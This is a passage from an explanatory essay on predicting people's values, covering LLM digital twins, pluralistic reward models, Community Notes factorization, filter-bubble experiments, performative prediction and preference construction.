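*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 19 new studies of people from Twin-2K, the dataset used in the graph study. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. The correlation shows how well the twins reproduced differences between people on the same question.

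| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Language model, no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Language model, 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Language model, full personal record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 means missing by about 1.5 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Compared with demographics, the full record raised the correlation, but its gain in accuracy could easily be chance. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with two people who share the same demographics and answer 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins with full records might answer 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by one point, but only the twins with full records put the two people in the right order.

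The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a full-record twin's answer differed by 0.252 of the scale from the real person's answer, but by only 0.132 from the answer of a twin based on demographics alone. Twins were also more accurate for people with moderate political views, as one would expect if their answers stay too close to the middle.

Peng and colleagues describe the twins' answers as "shrunk" toward the base model, meaning toward what the language model would say by default. This differs from the shrinkage in matrix factorization, which pulls predictions toward the average of real people's answers. The language model's default may not be the average of any group. In these studies, the twins were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people can be trusted, and more accepting of hiring algorithms.

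### Why interviews seemed to work better

Park and colleagues (2024) got more encouraging results by giving a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that on questions from the General Social Survey, twins built from interviews scored 0.83, compared with 0.74 for twins built only from demographics. These scores can't be compared directly with 0.748, because each is a twin's accuracy divided by how consistently the person answered the same questions two weeks later.

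The two teams also calculated correlations differently. Park and colleagues compared a twin's answers with one person's answers across many questions. As with pooled AUC, this can raise the score of a twin that has no personal information, because some differences between questions are easy to predict. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and compared the twins' answers with people's answers across many people, which removes that advantage. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports both kinds of correlation, and those across one person's answers were consistently higher.

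Measurement can't explain everything, though, because Park's interviews beat demographics on the same scale. This may be partly because the interviews contained more relevant information. A long conversation about someone's life could easily cover religion, family and politics, which the General Social Survey also asks about. The records Peng and colleagues used were mostly personality and cognitive tests, while the new studies asked about things like online privacy and luxury goods.

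Several results from 2026 fit this explanation. When Zhang and Ma had digital twins predict people's answers to a personality test, a small set of closely related facts worked nearly as well as everything known about the person, while demographics alone did worse. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) predicted whether 30 people would buy 20 products. A small language model was right 57 percent of the time with each person's full survey record, and 62 percent of the time when they replaced the record with answers to seven questions about self-control in spending and interest in uncommon brands, plus a rule for when each mattered. Larger models with the full record did no better than 62 percent. People who were asked again gave the same answer 85 percent of the time, so the twins were still far from the limit on accuracy.

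Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a long-running German survey and tested them on 183 of the survey's other questions. In the best of 60 set-ups, the correlation across people was 0.59, three times what Peng and colleagues found with the same kind of measure. The survey covers topics such as work, family and household equipment, so some of the hidden answers may have been facts about people's lives that were easy to work out from other answers. Even so, twins can apparently do well without an interview if their records contain enough related questions. The twins were also more accurate when the model got people's raw answers instead of a written summary.

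None of these studies compared an interview with a survey on equal terms, so interviews may have other advantages.

### One reward model for many people

Minority views can also get lost when everyone answers and the model fits the answers perfectly. Companies usually train a chatbot's reward model on many people's choices without data on who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved what such a model learns when people differ in ways it can't detect.

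Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. It could mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income Americans pay for college, but most of its users come from richer families and would prefer to read about something else. To put numbers on this, suppose 80 out of 100 students lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, and the other 20 gain 20 units. The average benefit of mentioning it is:

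(80 × −1 + 20 × 20)/100 = 3.2

But if each student picks the answer they prefer, the answer with the grant loses 80 percent of the time, and the reward model gives it the lower score. The same would happen if the 20 students gained 20,000 units each, because a choice between two answers doesn't record how much the person cares.

With only two answers, the model ranks the one most people prefer first. With more, it ranks each answer by its average chance of being preferred to each of the others. This gives the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule in which voters rank the candidates and higher places earn more points. The proof assumes that there is unlimited data and that people compare every pair of answers equally often.

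Suppose a chatbot can answer a question about assisted dying with a supportive essay, a balanced essay or a refusal. Sixty people prefer the supportive essay, then the balanced one, then the refusal. Forty prefer the balanced essay, then the refusal, then the supportive one.

| Answer | Against supportive | Against balanced | Against refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
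| Balanced | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The balanced essay gets the highest score, even though 60 percent of people prefer the supportive one to it. In this case the Borda count protects the minority, who would have liked the majority's favorite least. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 survey, describes the rule as favoring consensus candidates and smoothing over sharp disagreement. But the outcome depends on which answers the company included. Without the refusal, the supportive essay would win. The majority could also make the supportive essay win by lying. If the 60 people claimed to prefer the refusal to the balanced essay, the balanced essay's average would fall to 40 percent.

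Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such choices can always rank options correctly by average benefit. Asking people how strongly they feel would help the low-income students, but it would also reward exaggeration and give more influence to people with extreme views.

They propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. A wide range is a warning that people disagree for reasons the model can't detect. They tested it on a dataset in which people had picked the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others, without telling the model which were which. Its ranges were wider than when it learned from either kind of comparison alone. When answers were judged by the low end of their range, the model favored harmful answers to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training 13 percent of the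 time, compared with 25 percent for an ordinary reward model. But a wide range doesn't show who is on which side or how much they stand to lose.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) suggests fitting a personalized reward model for each of many people and having these models vote on a chatbot's answers under an explicit rule, which people could inspect and argue about. But if the only two options were to mention the grant or not, a vote would still go against mentioning it. It would be better to give different students different answers. Someone has to decide how to combine people's preferences only when everyone must get the same outcome, as with a law on hen cages.

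### Using factorization to find agreement

X, formerly Twitter, uses matrix factorization to find agreement between people who usually disagree. In its Community Notes program, users write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X decides which notes to show publicly. An early version of the program, called Birdwatch, chose notes that at least 84 percent of raters found helpful, but a group with similar politics could reach that threshold without anyone else's support.

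In March 2022, the company switched to the method described by Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*. Its formula is the same as for film ratings:

predicted rating = μ + bᵤ + bᵢ + pᵤ · qᵢ

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The offset bᵤ measures how generous the rater is. The model has only one factor, which in practice mostly separates left from right, so the last term is high when the rater and the note lean the same way. A film site would use that term to show people what suits them. Community Notes instead selects notes by their own offset, bᵢ, which measures the support that viewpoint and generosity don't explain. In the original version, a note needed an offset of at least 0.40 to be selected.

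For example, suppose μ is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and the rater factor is −1 for left-leaning raters and 1 for right-leaning ones. Two notes each have 100 ratings, of which 95 are "helpful". On the first note, 95 left-leaning raters said "helpful" and 5 right-leaning raters said "not helpful". A note factor of −0.5 and an offset of 0 fit these ratings, since they give predictions of 1 for the left and 0 for the right. On the second note, 95 percent of each side said "helpful", so the factor is 0 and the offset is 0.45. X would therefore show the second note but not the first.

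If only left-leaning raters have seen a note and all of them like it, a factor or an offset could explain their ratings equally well. Wojcik and colleagues penalize offsets five times as heavily as factors, so the model attributes five-sixths of the support to viewpoint and leaves an offset of only about 0.08. In effect, this corrects for selective answering. It doesn't require knowing the probability that a person would rate the note, because a rater's other ratings show which side they tend to take. But it can't establish agreement until some people from the other side have rated the note.

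### How well Community Notes works

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes in surveys of Twitter users. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by factorization were 41 percent less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. People who saw notes chosen by the old 84 percent rule were 22 percent less likely to agree. The researchers used that survey to choose their algorithm, so the 41 percent figure may overstate the effect, which was 26 percent in the next survey. Republicans rated the factorization notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler rules, and Democrats rated them about 3 points more helpful. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri also credit the switch to factorization with reducing polarization in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026).

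Notes probably also reduce the spread of misleading posts, though studies disagree about how much. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) estimates that reposts fall by 62 percent once a note appears. But notes often arrive after a post has spread widely, so they prevent a smaller share of all reposts. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found reductions of 55 percent for right-leaning posts and 42 percent for left-leaning ones. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites an analysis that found no effect on engagement.

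Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analyzed 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes and found that X had published only 10.85 percent of the notes. It published 27 percent of those about scams, but under 7 percent of those about immigration or about Israel and Gaza. So the program publishes the smallest share of notes on some of the topics where people disagree most. Some small language communities also had too few raters. X published 7.8 percent of notes in Greek, and nearly all of the shortfall disappeared when Andreou and Sirivianos compared notes with similar numbers of ratings.

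They also found that adding a second factor cut the error on hidden ratings by 6 percent, while a third made almost no difference. They interpret the second factor as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Some notes with at least 100 ratings barely divided left from right. Of these, X published 72 percent of the notes that didn't divide people on trust either, but only 12 percent of those that divided them most on trust. With one factor, a note that only trusting people find excellent looks much like one that everyone finds mediocre. A second factor helps tell them apart, but it wouldn't by itself lead X to publish more notes that divide people on trust, because their offsets are low either way. X may also be right to hold back notes that distrustful people reject.

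The same calculation could find moral statements or policies that people support across political camps. It would measure agreement among the people who answer, not whether they are right. If people on the left and right both opposed a ban on hen cages because it would make eggs more expensive, the ban would get a low offset no matter how much the hens suffered.

Choosing whose ratings the program should count is also difficult. Andreou and Sirivianos cite simulations in which small coordinated groups could influence which notes appeared. To keep out careless or malicious raters, the original version counted people's ratings only if at least 66 percent of their early ratings matched the model's first estimate of each note's outcome. This rule could also exclude someone who sincerely and consistently held an unusual view.

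## Filter bubbles and feedback loops

A model can misjudge unusual people even if nobody acts on its predictions. Recommender systems cause further problems because they use their predictions to choose what to show people, then learn from the responses. People tend to lump several of these problems together as "filter bubbles".

A filter bubble is a narrowing of what a person sees, caused by a system that selects content for them based on their past behavior. Eli Pariser popularized the term in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly hear opinions they already hold. Homogenization means that different people become more alike in what they watch, read or choose. A feedback loop is a process in which a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from.

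Echo chambers, filter bubbles, homogenization and feedback loops can each happen without the others. A village where everyone votes the same way can be an echo chamber without any software. A site that learns people's tastes once, then shows one person only opera and another only boxing, puts both in filter bubbles without making them alike. If every school assigns the same ten novels, students' reading becomes more homogeneous, even though nobody chose the books based on what each student had read. A spam filter that learns from the messages people move out of their junk folders is in a feedback loop, which may only make it better at catching spam.

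The argument that filter bubbles distort people's views makes four claims:

1. The system infers a person's tastes from their behavior.
2. It then shows them a narrower range of things.
3. They would not have narrowed their range as much by themselves.
4. The narrower range changes what they think.

Recommender systems clearly do infer tastes, at least roughly. The evidence for the other claims is more mixed.

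### Would people have narrowed their range anyway?

Nguyen (2014) and other GroupLens researchers tested whether MovieLens narrows what people watch. They dropped each user's first 15 ratings and those from the next three months, then divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten. They compared people who followed recommendations in at least half of their blocks with people who never followed any, using tags that describe each film's content to measure how similar the films in a block were.

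A study of MovieLens found that the site recommended a narrower range of films over time, and that its users watched a narrower range too. But people who followed the recommendations narrowed their viewing less than people who ignored them. Users chose whether to follow recommendations, so those who did may have been more curious to begin with. The study therefore can't show that recommendations kept anyone's viewing broad. But viewing also narrowed among people who ignored the recommendations, so narrowing alone isn't evidence of a filter bubble.

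Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, reproduced this pattern in a simulation. It could arise because someone who enjoys a western learns that they would probably like another, but learns nothing about musicals, so they stick to westerns. A recommendation can tell them about a musical worth trying. In the simulation, recommendations broadened what each person consumed but also made people more alike. For example, if one person watches only westerns and another only musicals, and a site persuades both to watch the same hits from five genres, each watches a wider range of films, but their viewing becomes more similar.

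Political videos are a more worrying case than films. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, wrote bots that logged in to YouTube and copied the viewing of 125 real people, 93 of whom were in a group that watched mostly far-right political videos. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three chose from YouTube's recommendations by simple rules, such as always taking the top suggestion in the sidebar.

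On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for people with moderate tastes and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. The bots' viewing also didn't become more extreme over the 60 videos. In a second experiment, some bots switched from far-right to moderate videos. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate ones, though the homepage still showed a few after 90.

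This is good evidence that, by 2023, YouTube's recommendations weren't generally pushing people to extremes. It is weaker evidence about what people would watch without recommendations, because the real histories probably included many videos found through recommendations, and years of using YouTube may have shaped people's tastes. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured how partisan the videos were, not how varied they were. And YouTube had changed its system in 2019, so earlier complaints may have been right.

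*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* used 2020 data on all active adult Facebook users in the US and reports that most of what people saw came from sources that shared their politics. But people choose their own friends and pages, so they may have created much of this echo chamber themselves.

### Do different feeds change people's views?

The same study tested whether like-minded posts affect people's opinions. In an experiment with 23,377 users during the 2020 US election, the researchers cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third. People saw more from other sources and less uncivil language, but the researchers detected no change in any of eight measures of their attitudes, including how extreme their views were and how they felt about the other party.

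In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested a bigger change during the same election. For three months, they showed some Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Again, the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

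However, switching off an algorithm may not undo its earlier effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested switching it on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, they paid X users to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study. The table shows how switching changed people's answers, compared with people who kept their existing feed.

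| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Calls investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |

Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on moved people's answers to all the questions on policy and current events, combined, by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no statistically significant effects. Neither switch measurably changed which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

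Part of the explanation may be that the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists. People who then went back to a chronological feed would still see those accounts' posts. This could also explain why switching off the algorithm had no detectable effect on Facebook and Instagram. But only about a quarter of the participants had used the chronological feed before the study, and they had chosen it, so they may also react differently to the same posts than the others.

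A filter bubble doesn't seem to have caused the shift in opinion. The algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts that Democrats saw from 5.4 to 9.3 percent, so their feeds became less one-sided in this respect. It pushed people in the same direction rather than further toward their own side, although it promoted activists from each user's own side most strongly.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a filter bubble more directly in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, people chose the next from four recommendations. Some people got three recommendations that took the same side as the last video, while others got an even split between the sides. People watched up to five videos, for about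 23 minutes on average.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. But in most comparisons people's opinions didn't measurably change. The largest statistically significant effect was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, among moderates who had started with a conservative video about the minimum wage. The experiments were large enough to detect average effects of about 0.02 to 0.04. In a fourth experiment, showing people increasingly extreme videos also made no measurable difference compared with showing them videos that stayed equally extreme.

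The tone of posts may matter more than which side they take. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rerank X feeds during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified posts that combined several kinds of political hostility, such as contempt for the other party and support for undemocratic practices. For a week, the extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. Among the 1,256 people who finished, those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party on a scale of 0 to 100, while those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder.

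Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the national trend, which sounds larger than 2 degrees. The size of the warming is also uncertain, and could have been anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. People who saw more hostile posts reported more anger and sadness while scrolling, but there was no clear difference at the end of the study.

None of these experiments can show what years of exposure do. A change too small to detect after 23 minutes could build up over a decade or disappear by the next morning. The experiments could also miss a strong effect on a few people. Changing one person's feed doesn't change what their friends post or what politicians decide to say, so an experiment on individuals can miss effects on a whole society. On present evidence, feeds can change some opinions and feelings slightly, but there is little sign that narrowing what people see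 is the main cause.

### Learning from its own recommendations

Even if recommendations don't change anyone's tastes, they can distort the data a system learns from. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, every user picked one item, based on how much they expected to enjoy it and how high it ranked in their recommendations. Ten new items arrived each round. They compared several kinds of recommender, including matrix factorization, with an ideal one that knew exactly how much each user would enjoy every item.

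To measure homogenization, they paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. If two people each picked ten items and had five in common, the result is 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should often pick the same things, so overlap is a problem only if it exceeds what ideal recommendations would produce.

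When the researchers trained a recommender once, the excess overlap was small and soon faded. When they retrained it every round on all the choices so far, the excess kept growing, without a matching gain in how much users enjoyed what they chose. Users who did worst compared with ideal recommendations also tended to be the most homogenized.

Suppose a recommender ranks a cooking show first for someone who mildly likes cooking. They pick it partly because it is at the top, but the system records the choice as evidence of taste and then ranks more cooking shows first for them and for people like them. Tests that use these recorded choices also favor recommenders similar to the one that influenced them, a problem Resnick and colleagues noticed on Usenet.

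The simulation probably leaves out much of the benefit of recommendations. On average, its users already knew 98 percent of what they would get from an item, so they had little to learn from a recommender. Real people know much less about a film they haven't heard of.

Recommendations can also change how people behave. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. Suppose a news site shows Dana more stories about animals the more often it expects her to click on one. If it expects a click on a share θ of her visits, the true share is:

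0.2 + 0.5θ

If the site starts by predicting 0.2, Dana clicks on 0.3 of her visits. The site retrains and predicts 0.3, and the true share rises to 0.35. This continues until the prediction and the true share both reach 0.4, which Perdomo and colleagues would call a performatively stable point. The site's prediction is then exactly right, but Dana clicks twice as often as she would if the site didn't promote these stories. Accurate predictions therefore don't prove that a system hasn't influenced people.

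The site could lower its error by making Dana easier to predict. If a click counts as 1 and no click as 0, the average squared error is 0.2 + 0.1θ. This is 0.24 at the stable point, but 0.2 if the site predicts that she will never click and stops promoting the stories. So a system that learned to minimize its error might steer people toward whatever behavior is most predictable.

### The lock-in hypothesis

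The news site's predictions settle because raising a prediction by 1 point raises Dana's clicks by only half a point. If her clicks rose by more than a point, each change would be bigger than the last until something else limited them.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) suggests that chatbots and their users may be in a loop of this second kind. A company trains a chatbot on what people write, and the chatbot repeats popular beliefs to its users, who become more confident in them. The company then trains the next version on what those users now write. The hypothesis is that this eventually leaves a whole population stuck with false beliefs.

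In their mathematical model, people try to estimate some quantity and get a little new evidence each round. They share their estimates with a chatbot, which combines them and reports the result back. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, even though it partly repeats what they told the chatbot earlier, so they count their own evidence twice. Let λ₁ be the weight the chatbot gives each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the chatbot's, where 1 means as much as one's own. Everyone's beliefs settle on a wrong answer if:

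number of people × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, setting both weights slightly above 0.1 is enough to cross the threshold. Confidence in the early estimates then grows too fast for new evidence to correct them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people may give each other less weight in larger groups, so a large population doesn't automatically cross the threshold.

The proof also doesn't establish how wrong the final answer will be. The early average of 100 people could be close to the truth if their errors are independent, but not if they all start with the same prejudice. For moral questions that may have no provably correct answer, the concern is that early opinions would outweigh everything people learn or think of later.

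Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all played by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents had opinions on topics such as whether population decline is good for young people, and they repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one extreme. The same model also played the authority, and the instructions specified how far agents should trust it, so the result might reflect GPT-4.1-Nano's behavior more than people's.

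Their evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages were. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of three switches to a new version. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a decline after new versions, but only two results were statistically significant.

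This evidence is suggestive at best. A new version might attract different users or be better at different tasks, and people can write about fewer topics without changing their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops happened and call for randomized experiments.

They also argue that personalizing chatbots would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. With one person and one chatbot, the condition becomes λ₁ × λ₂ > 1, so at least one of them must give the other's belief more weight than its own. A model of Dana's values might well give her belief more weight, since nearly all its information about her values comes from her.

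### A system that stops asking

A system that predicts people's values could create a filter bubble if it acted on its prediction about someone, stopped checking it with them, and collected only their responses to options it had chosen.

Suppose a charity app suggests small donations to Dana, either to a hen welfare group or to a food bank. She would accept 80 percent of the hen suggestions and 60 percent of the food bank ones. But the app knows only that she once answered "no" to a ban on hen cages, just after paying more than usual for eggs. It counts that answer as one rejected hen suggestion and estimates her chance of accepting each cause as:

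(suggestions accepted + 1) / (suggestions made + 2)

This shrinks both estimates toward 50 percent. The app always suggests the cause with the higher estimate, ten times per round.

| | Suggestions | Accepted | Estimate for hens | Estimate for food bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 33% | 50% |
| Round 1 | 10 food bank | 6 | 33% | 58% |
| Round 2 | 10 food bank | 6 | 33% | 59% |
| Round 3 | 10 food bank | 6 | 33% | 59% |

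After three rounds, the app's estimate for the food bank is within a percentage point of the truth. Anyone who checked its predictions against its records would think its picture of Dana was accurate. Its estimate for hens is off by 47 points, but it never makes a suggestion about hens, so she has no chance to correct it. She also has no obvious reason to complain, because she likes most of the app's suggestions.

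Data from other people could correct the mistake, for example if donors like Dana often supported hens. But if the app treats those donors the same way, they will have had few chances to support hens.

YouTube users can search for other videos, which gives the recommender one way to detect that their tastes have changed. Dana can only respond to the app's suggestions. A search box, or a page where she could see and correct the app's guesses, would help, but only if she thought to use it.

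### Exploring, checking and asking again

The app could pick one suggestion in ten at random and use it to try the cause with the lower estimate. After three rounds, Dana would have received three hen suggestions. There is about an even chance that she would accept all three (0.8³ = 0.51), which would raise the estimate for hens to 67 percent and put hens ahead. If she turned one down, the estimate would be 50 percent, and the app would need more time.

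This exploration gives worse suggestions to people the app was right about. Someone who would accept 60 percent of food bank suggestions but only 20 percent of hen ones would accept about 4 fewer suggestions in every 100. But without exploration, the app's mistake means Dana accepts 20 fewer in every 100, so exploring is worthwhile even if the app is right about most people.

Exploration also makes inverse propensity weighting easier, because the app sets the chance of each suggestion and can record it. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make simulated users both better off and less homogenized. The original app can't use this method because its chance of suggesting hens is zero.

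Recommending things a person is not predicted to like is only reasonable when a wrong guess does little harm. A system that helps choose medical treatment shouldn't test its model of a patient by picking a treatment it predicts they wouldn't want. It would have to ask questions instead, preferably while the patient is well enough to answer.

To check for mistakes, the app's makers could ask users random questions and keep the answers out of the training data. Asking 400 people one question each would measure overall accuracy to within about 5 percentage points. That could reveal that the app is often wrong about hens, but not whether it is wrong about Dana. Random questions also take up users' time and patience, which could have gone to more informative questions.

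Repeating questions from time to time would probably have caught the app's mistake about Dana, who would say "yes" to the ban on eight days out of ten. But a single new answer could be noise, as in the kidney study, so the app would need to ask several times about the things that matter most, which would annoy some users.

Asking again also can't show whether the app itself has changed someone's view. After a year of nothing but food bank suggestions, Dana might have stopped thinking about hens, and a second "no" could be sincere. To find out, the makers could give a random group of users an even mix of suggestions all year and compare their answers with everyone else's. Some people in that group would get worse suggestions than they otherwise would. Switching the app off for a month would be easier, but the experiment on X suggests that the app's effects could last longer than that.

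## When a prediction changes the value it predicts

The charity app could change Dana's view slowly through what it showed her. A system can also influence a person's answer immediately by telling them what it predicts. How much that matters depends partly on whether the person already had an answer, and psychologists have found that people sometimes don't seem to have one before they are asked.

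### Two bets and two ways of asking

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. On average, the safe bet was worth $3.95 and the long shot $3.94.

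The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. But 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot whenever they had chosen the safe bet.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between two bets. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and reduce it to allow for the risk, but not by enough. When they choose between bets, they have no such starting point and pay more attention to the chance of winning.

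In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argues that people often construct a preference as they answer a question, instead of reporting one they already had. He quotes a comparison with three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the third umpire's view.

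Economists tried hard to eliminate the reversals. Grether and Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the experiments, including that psychologists had run them, and still found reversals after correcting for these flaws. A later study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman attributed about 90 percent of reversals to the change in how the researchers asked the question.

### Construction, noise, learning and manipulation

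Construction differs from noise because it makes answers vary systematically with how people are asked. In 42.5 percent of pairs, the students chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In only 3.1 percent did they choose the long shot but put a higher price on the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that random errors around a fixed preference could not produce these proportions, however common the errors were. Even the average of many prices from the same student would therefore favor the long shot.

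Learning changes an answer because the person finds out something relevant. Dana might change her mind about cages after reading how often hens injure each other, and she could say what had persuaded her. The students had learned nothing new about the bets in the time between choosing and pricing them.

Manipulation requires someone to change another person's answer in a way that person would object to if they understood it. Construction can occur without manipulation, but it makes manipulation easier. A campaigner who knew which way of asking about hen cages produced more support could ask only that way.

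It can be hard to tell whether people are constructing a preference or learning one they already had. Slovic describes market experiments in which repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency eliminated preference reversals. The traders may have discovered what they had preferred all along, or they may have settled on a consistent preference because inconsistency was costing them money.

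In another of Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, 14 men played the bets for real money. The researchers interviewed 11 of them and pressed them to resolve their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after hearing how they could lose points indefinitely by buying the long shot at their own high price, swapping it for the safe bet they preferred, selling that back at their own lower price, and starting again. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt.

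### Ratings that follow the prediction

Many recommender systems show people a predicted rating before they give their own. *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) tested the effect of this by having MovieLens users re-rate films while the site displayed predictions, some of which the researchers had altered. Users tended to rate toward the displayed prediction, whether or not it was accurate, but they could detect when a system was manipulating its predictions.

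In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) asked people to rate television programs immediately after watching them, and the displayed ratings still influenced people's own. This makes it less likely that the people who rated films only half remembered them and used the prediction to fill the gap. The effect grew steadily as the displayed rating moved further from the system's real prediction, and it depended on how reliable people thought the system was.

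Showing people a predicted rating can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose someone would give a film 3 stars if they saw no prediction, and seeing one moves their rating 30 percent of the way toward it. The site predicts 4 stars, so they give the film 3.3. The site's measured error is now 0.7 stars instead of 1, and its squared error has fallen by about half, even though the prediction is no better.

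If the site then displayed 3.3 and asked again, the person would answer 3.09, and further rounds would bring their answers back to 3. But people usually rate a film once, so the 3.3 stays in the data and affects predictions for others. The return to 3 also assumes that the person had a stable opinion before they saw the prediction. Without one, there would be no reason to expect their answers to return to 3.

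Asking users for a rating before showing them the prediction keeps the prediction from influencing their answer. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) found that when a site has to show predicted ratings first, the way it displays them affects how much they bias users' own ratings.

### Hearing what kind of person you are

A prediction can also change how people see themselves. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) examines advertisements that companies target at people based on their online behavior. Such an advertisement implies a label, so someone who knows they were shown an advertisement for hiking boots because of their browsing may conclude that they seem outdoorsy.

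Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes one of the experiments, in which 188 students spent ten minutes online and then all saw the same advertisement for a fictional restaurant serving "sophisticated" American food. The researchers told some students that the advertisement reflected their browsing, told others that it reflected traits such as their age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation. Students in the browsing group were more likely to think the advertisement implied they had sophisticated tastes and to say they would buy a discount coupon for the restaurant. The explanation based on traits such as age and gender had no such effect.

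In another experiment, people who thought their behavior had prompted an advertisement for an environmentally friendly product saw themselves as greener and were more likely to donate to an environmental cause. But the label an advertisement implied had to be plausible. Advertisements for outdoor products had no effect on people with no interest in the outdoors.

If a website told Dana "You care more about food banks than animal welfare", it would be labeling her far more openly than an advertisement does. The label would also be based on her behavior, as the effective labels in these experiments were. A wrong but believable label is more worrying than an absurd one, which would probably do little harm because she would dismiss it, and many of a fairly accurate model's mistakes will be believable. However, the experiments measured small, immediate effects, and buying a coupon for dinner is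 a much smaller step than changing one's moral priorities.

### Do moral views move as easily?

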